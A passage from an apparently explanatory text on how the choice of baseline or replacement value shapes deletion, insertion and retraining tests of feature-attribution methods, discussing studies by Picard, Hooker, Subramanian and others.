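Each baseline wins the test that uses it. In general, if a test replaces feature i with c_i, the output of a linear model falls by

w_i (x_i − c_i)

When a test removes a feature by replacing its value, the drop in output is the feature's occlusion score with the replacement value as the baseline. In a model without interactions, the output falls fastest if the test removes the features with the largest scores first, so occlusion with the test's own replacement values always gives the best possible order. In a model with interactions, this guarantee covers only the first removal, because later effects depend on what the test has already removed.

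In a linear model, shuffling a feature gives the same average output as replacing it with its mean, so a test based on shuffling also favours a mean baseline, even though it uses real values. The ancestry study measured accuracy instead of the output, so this applies to it only approximately. Its nearest-neighbour results are better evidence for the average genotype, because a similar person's values need not be close to the overall average.

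The choice of replacement value can reverse a test's result. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) ranked the pixels of handwritten zeros and ones by the gradient of the network's loss, a measure of its error. Replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the minimum or mean value lowered accuracy sharply, while replacing the lowest-ranked ones did little harm. With the maximum value, the pattern reversed.

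The signs of the gradients probably explain this. The team gave the highest ranks to pixels where a brighter value would reduce the error. Darkening those pixels therefore harms the prediction, while setting them to the maximum brightens them and improves it.

### A proof for linear models

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that deletion tests with different replacement values favour different attribution methods, even for a linear model. Occlusion, gradient × input, integrated gradients and RISE (which averages the model's output over many random masks) give the best possible order when the test replaces features with zero. They all rank the features by w_i x_i, which is the formula above with c_i = 0.

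Their second result is for a test that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of replacing it. They conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal for this test, because both rank the features by w_i.

The second proof seems to have the order backwards. The added random number averages 0.5, so disturbing feature i raises the output by 0.5 × w_i on average. With weights of 3 and 1, the increases are 1.5 and 0.5. The output therefore stays low longest when the feature with the smaller weight is disturbed first, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. If the random number averaged zero, every order would give the same expected output.

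The mistake does not undermine the main point that no single ranking is best on both tests for every input, because the best order depends on w_i x_i when the test uses zeros and only on w_i when it adds noise. The general rule also still holds. Adding 0.5 to a feature is the same as replacing x_i with x_i + 0.5, and occlusion with that baseline gives scores of −0.5 × w_i, which rank the features correctly.

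### What happened with real image classifiers?

The team then checked how much this matters for a deep network. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs and repeated the deletion test with different replacements. The study's 11 replacements included zero, the mean and median colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so someone promoting a particular method could choose a test that favoured it.

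Picard and colleagues used the Xplique library's default settings for every method, so their baseline for occlusion was zero. If a test replaced inputs with a different value, occlusion could therefore have done poorly simply because the two values did not match.

They also ran an insertion test, which starts with a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. The rankings were much more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. They suggest that methods score well on this test mostly by making the image recognisable again in a few steps. The rankings were less stable on a second type of network, a vision transformer.

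### Removing information without creating unrealistic inputs

According to Picard and colleagues, a good baseline for these tests should remove the information in the pixels it covers and leave an image that still resembles the training data. They measured the loss of information by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and the resemblance by the altered image's distance to the most similar training image in the network's internal representation.

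None of the existing replacements did well at both removing information and keeping images realistic. Those that removed more information produced less realistic images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated a related problem by including random noise among the attribution methods it compared. Removing scattered pixels makes an image unlike the training data, so the output falls partly because of the pattern of gaps, not only because of the lost information.

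Replacing the pixels with realistic content from an image generator doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises an animal by the snow behind it. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The prediction hardly changes, so an attribution that correctly highlighted the snow scores poorly.

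One proposed replacement depends on the model but not on the image under test. The method searches for an image that makes every value entering the network's final layer as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constants affect the prediction. To keep the image natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and changes only how the frequencies line up.

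This baseline balanced the two requirements better than the others. However, its design gives it an advantage on both measures. The search pushes the final layer's inputs towards zero, which tends to lower the class scores, and Picard and colleagues note that it also limits the distance to the nearest training image. They do not show that tests using this baseline identify the most accurate attribution method. They also acknowledge that the search may fail to find the best image.

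Occlusion poses a further difficulty, because an image that carries no information for the network when shown whole may become informative when the analyst pastes a piece of it into a photograph.

### Do several tests or combined scores help?

Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues used several kinds of corruption, which makes it harder for a baseline to score best only because it matches the test. In their study, the average genotype did well under both shuffling and nearest-neighbour replacement. But if the tests disagree, someone still has to decide which matters more. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the tests use similar replacements, such as the mean and shuffled values.

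According to Picard and colleagues, Blücher and colleagues proposed a score in 2024 that combines two tests by subtracting the deletion result from the insertion result. Blücher's team had found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the choice of replacement, and the combined score made the ranking more stable.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined score on 12 methods with 10 replacements and found it as unstable as its two parts. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to that study's replacements, which removed relatively little information. The combined score may therefore help when the replacements are similar, although it is least needed in that case.

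The risk model shows why subtraction can't solve the problem in general. With two features, the combined score is the average output for the reverse order minus the average output for the chosen order. The preferred order still depends on the replacement, because the score for putting creatinine first is 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3 with means but 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5 with zeros.

### Does retraining make the test fair?

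In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean of each colour channel, then trained a new network from scratch. If the new network is much less accurate, the replaced pixels probably contained useful information.

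A network that classified 76.68% of the original photographs correctly was right on only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from its inability to handle altered images, not from a lack of information in them.

In the retraining test, popular attribution methods such as plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random rankings, and often worse. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image did much better. The team did not test occlusion and used a black baseline for integrated gradients, so the result is not evidence against a mean baseline.

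A check of the retraining test used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the answer. Features were removed in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for retraining, but the example also shows a limitation of the method. All 16 features contain the same random noise. A linear model fitted to these data can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other 4. Removing the 12 harms the original model, which uses them, but a retrained model can cancel the noise with the 4 informative features alone. Retraining correctly shows that the 12 features are unnecessary, but it doesn't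 show whether the original model used them, which is what an occlusion score is meant to measure.

Redundancy causes the same difficulty in real data, because a retrained model can use correlated features in place of the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the test has removed every copy of the information, and that the retrained network differs from the one that produced the attributions.

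The pattern of missing pixels, called the mask, can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates this information from the information in the pixel values. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, ranked pixels using the correct label, so the positions of the highest-ranked pixels could reveal it. When they kept only the top 2 of 784 pixels and filled the rest with the mean, the network still classified 99.5% of the digits correctly, without retraining. When they filled the rest with the minimum value, accuracy was only 78.7%.

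Retraining does not remove every bias between methods either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test persistently favours blurry attribution maps.

One retraining study, *GANMEX* (2020), did include occlusion. Its method explains why a classifier chose one class over another by comparing the image with a generated version that belongs to the other class. This generated baseline did better than a zero baseline in a retraining test, and occlusion with the generated baseline did best. The result is encouraging for realistic baselines on images, but the choice of which pixels to remove depended on each image's correct class, so the gaps themselves could have helped the retrained classifiers.

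### What can data with known effects settle?

In simulated data, researchers know how each feature affects the outcome, so they can check attributions without removing features. Koenen and Wright did this and found that, on unstandardised data, mean baselines recovered the accuracy lost with zero baselines.

Even then, researchers have to decide what counts as important. Suppose a laboratory's machine drifts, so that by the afternoon every blood result is too high or too low. A control sample measures the drift. The control reading contains no information about a patient's health, but a good model subtracts it from the patient's result. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and the 12 uninformative features in the retraining example have the same role.

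*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that a deletion test on a simple linear model gives importance to a suppressor. Occlusion would too. This correctly describes what the model uses, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know which measurements are related to the disease. The paper also notes that deletion tests can themselves count as attribution methods, which is why their results depend so much on the replacement value.

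Testing against known effects cannot show which baseline is best either. In the invented risk model, the same blood pressure has three correct scores, one each against the mean, the clinical target and the minimum. A simulation could test whether a trained network reproduces these scores, and might show that the network is unreliable near the minimum, where the training data include few patients. But if the network reproduces all three, the choice between them depends on which comparison the doctor wants.
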